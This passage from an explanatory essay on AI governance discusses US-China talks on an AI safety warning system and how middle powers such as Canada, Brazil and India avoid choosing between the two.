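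Whether the two countries can cooperate depends on the subject, though. Experts quoted in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) saw room for cooperation on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity and crisis management. Neither government would have to change how it treats its citizens to join a warning system, and a failed warning system would be easier to survive than a failed treaty limiting AI development. The deal therefore cannot show that two such different states would keep an agreement that required sacrifices.

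The talks also complicate both sides' views of exclusion. Washington kept its chip controls and still got the talks, which counts against the claim that controls make cooperation impossible. But Beijing agreed to talk without accepting democratic values or American rules, so the talks did not require shared values.

### Governments and scholars who reject the choice

A dialogue between two governments excludes every other democracy as well as every other autocracy. When a reporter asked in September whether the talks would be enough to govern AI worldwide, China's foreign ministry spokesperson said the UN should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). By contrast, Kratsios, who now directs the White House science office, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".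 In 2020 he had promoted an international partnership as democracy's answer to China, but by 2026 he was warning against international control of any kind.

Aditya Vashistha, who leads Cornell University's Global AI Initiative, objects that countries other than the United States and China have little say in how companies build and test AI or how governments regulate it (*America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, 2026). Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, similarly said that AI must not become the privilege of a few countries when he hosted the BRICS group of emerging economies in July 2025. The group, which includes China, India and South Africa, asked the UN to lead on AI governance.

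Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, said at Davos in January 2026 that his country was working with like-minded democracies so that it would not be "forced to choose between hegemons and hyper-scalers" (the giant cloud companies). He rejects the choice between Washington and Beijing but keeps the idea of a club of democracies.

The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a left-leaning think tank, argues that neither the United States nor China offers democratic AI. It compares China's network of nearly 700 million surveillance cameras with American immigration officers' use of AI to find migrants. It also claims that civil society has no material influence on AI in either country. That claim is too strong for the United States, where campaigners have won city bans on facial recognition and the press has exposed misuse of police databases.

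Its better argument is about the obstacles facing middle powers such as Canada, Germany, Brazil and South Africa. Google, Microsoft and Amazon control most of the cloud computing that large AI projects depend on. Ten American technology lobby groups have filed 260 complaints with US trade negotiators about digital rules in more than 40 countries, and Canada, Brazil and the EU are among the main targets. A government that wants to regulate AI may therefore come under American pressure whether or not it is a democracy.

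The think tank wants these countries to enforce their existing labour, competition and human rights laws, attach conditions to trade agreements, and build publicly owned AI. It admits that Canada is a poor example of this plan, because its proposed AI law died in parliament after years of controversy. Publicly owned models would also need chips, which for now these countries would mostly have to buy from Nvidia under American export rules.

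India has found another way to avoid choosing a side. It belongs to the Global Partnership on AI, Pax Silica and BRICS, and in February 2026 it hosted the largest AI summit so far. Few countries have a market large enough to be welcome in all three groups.
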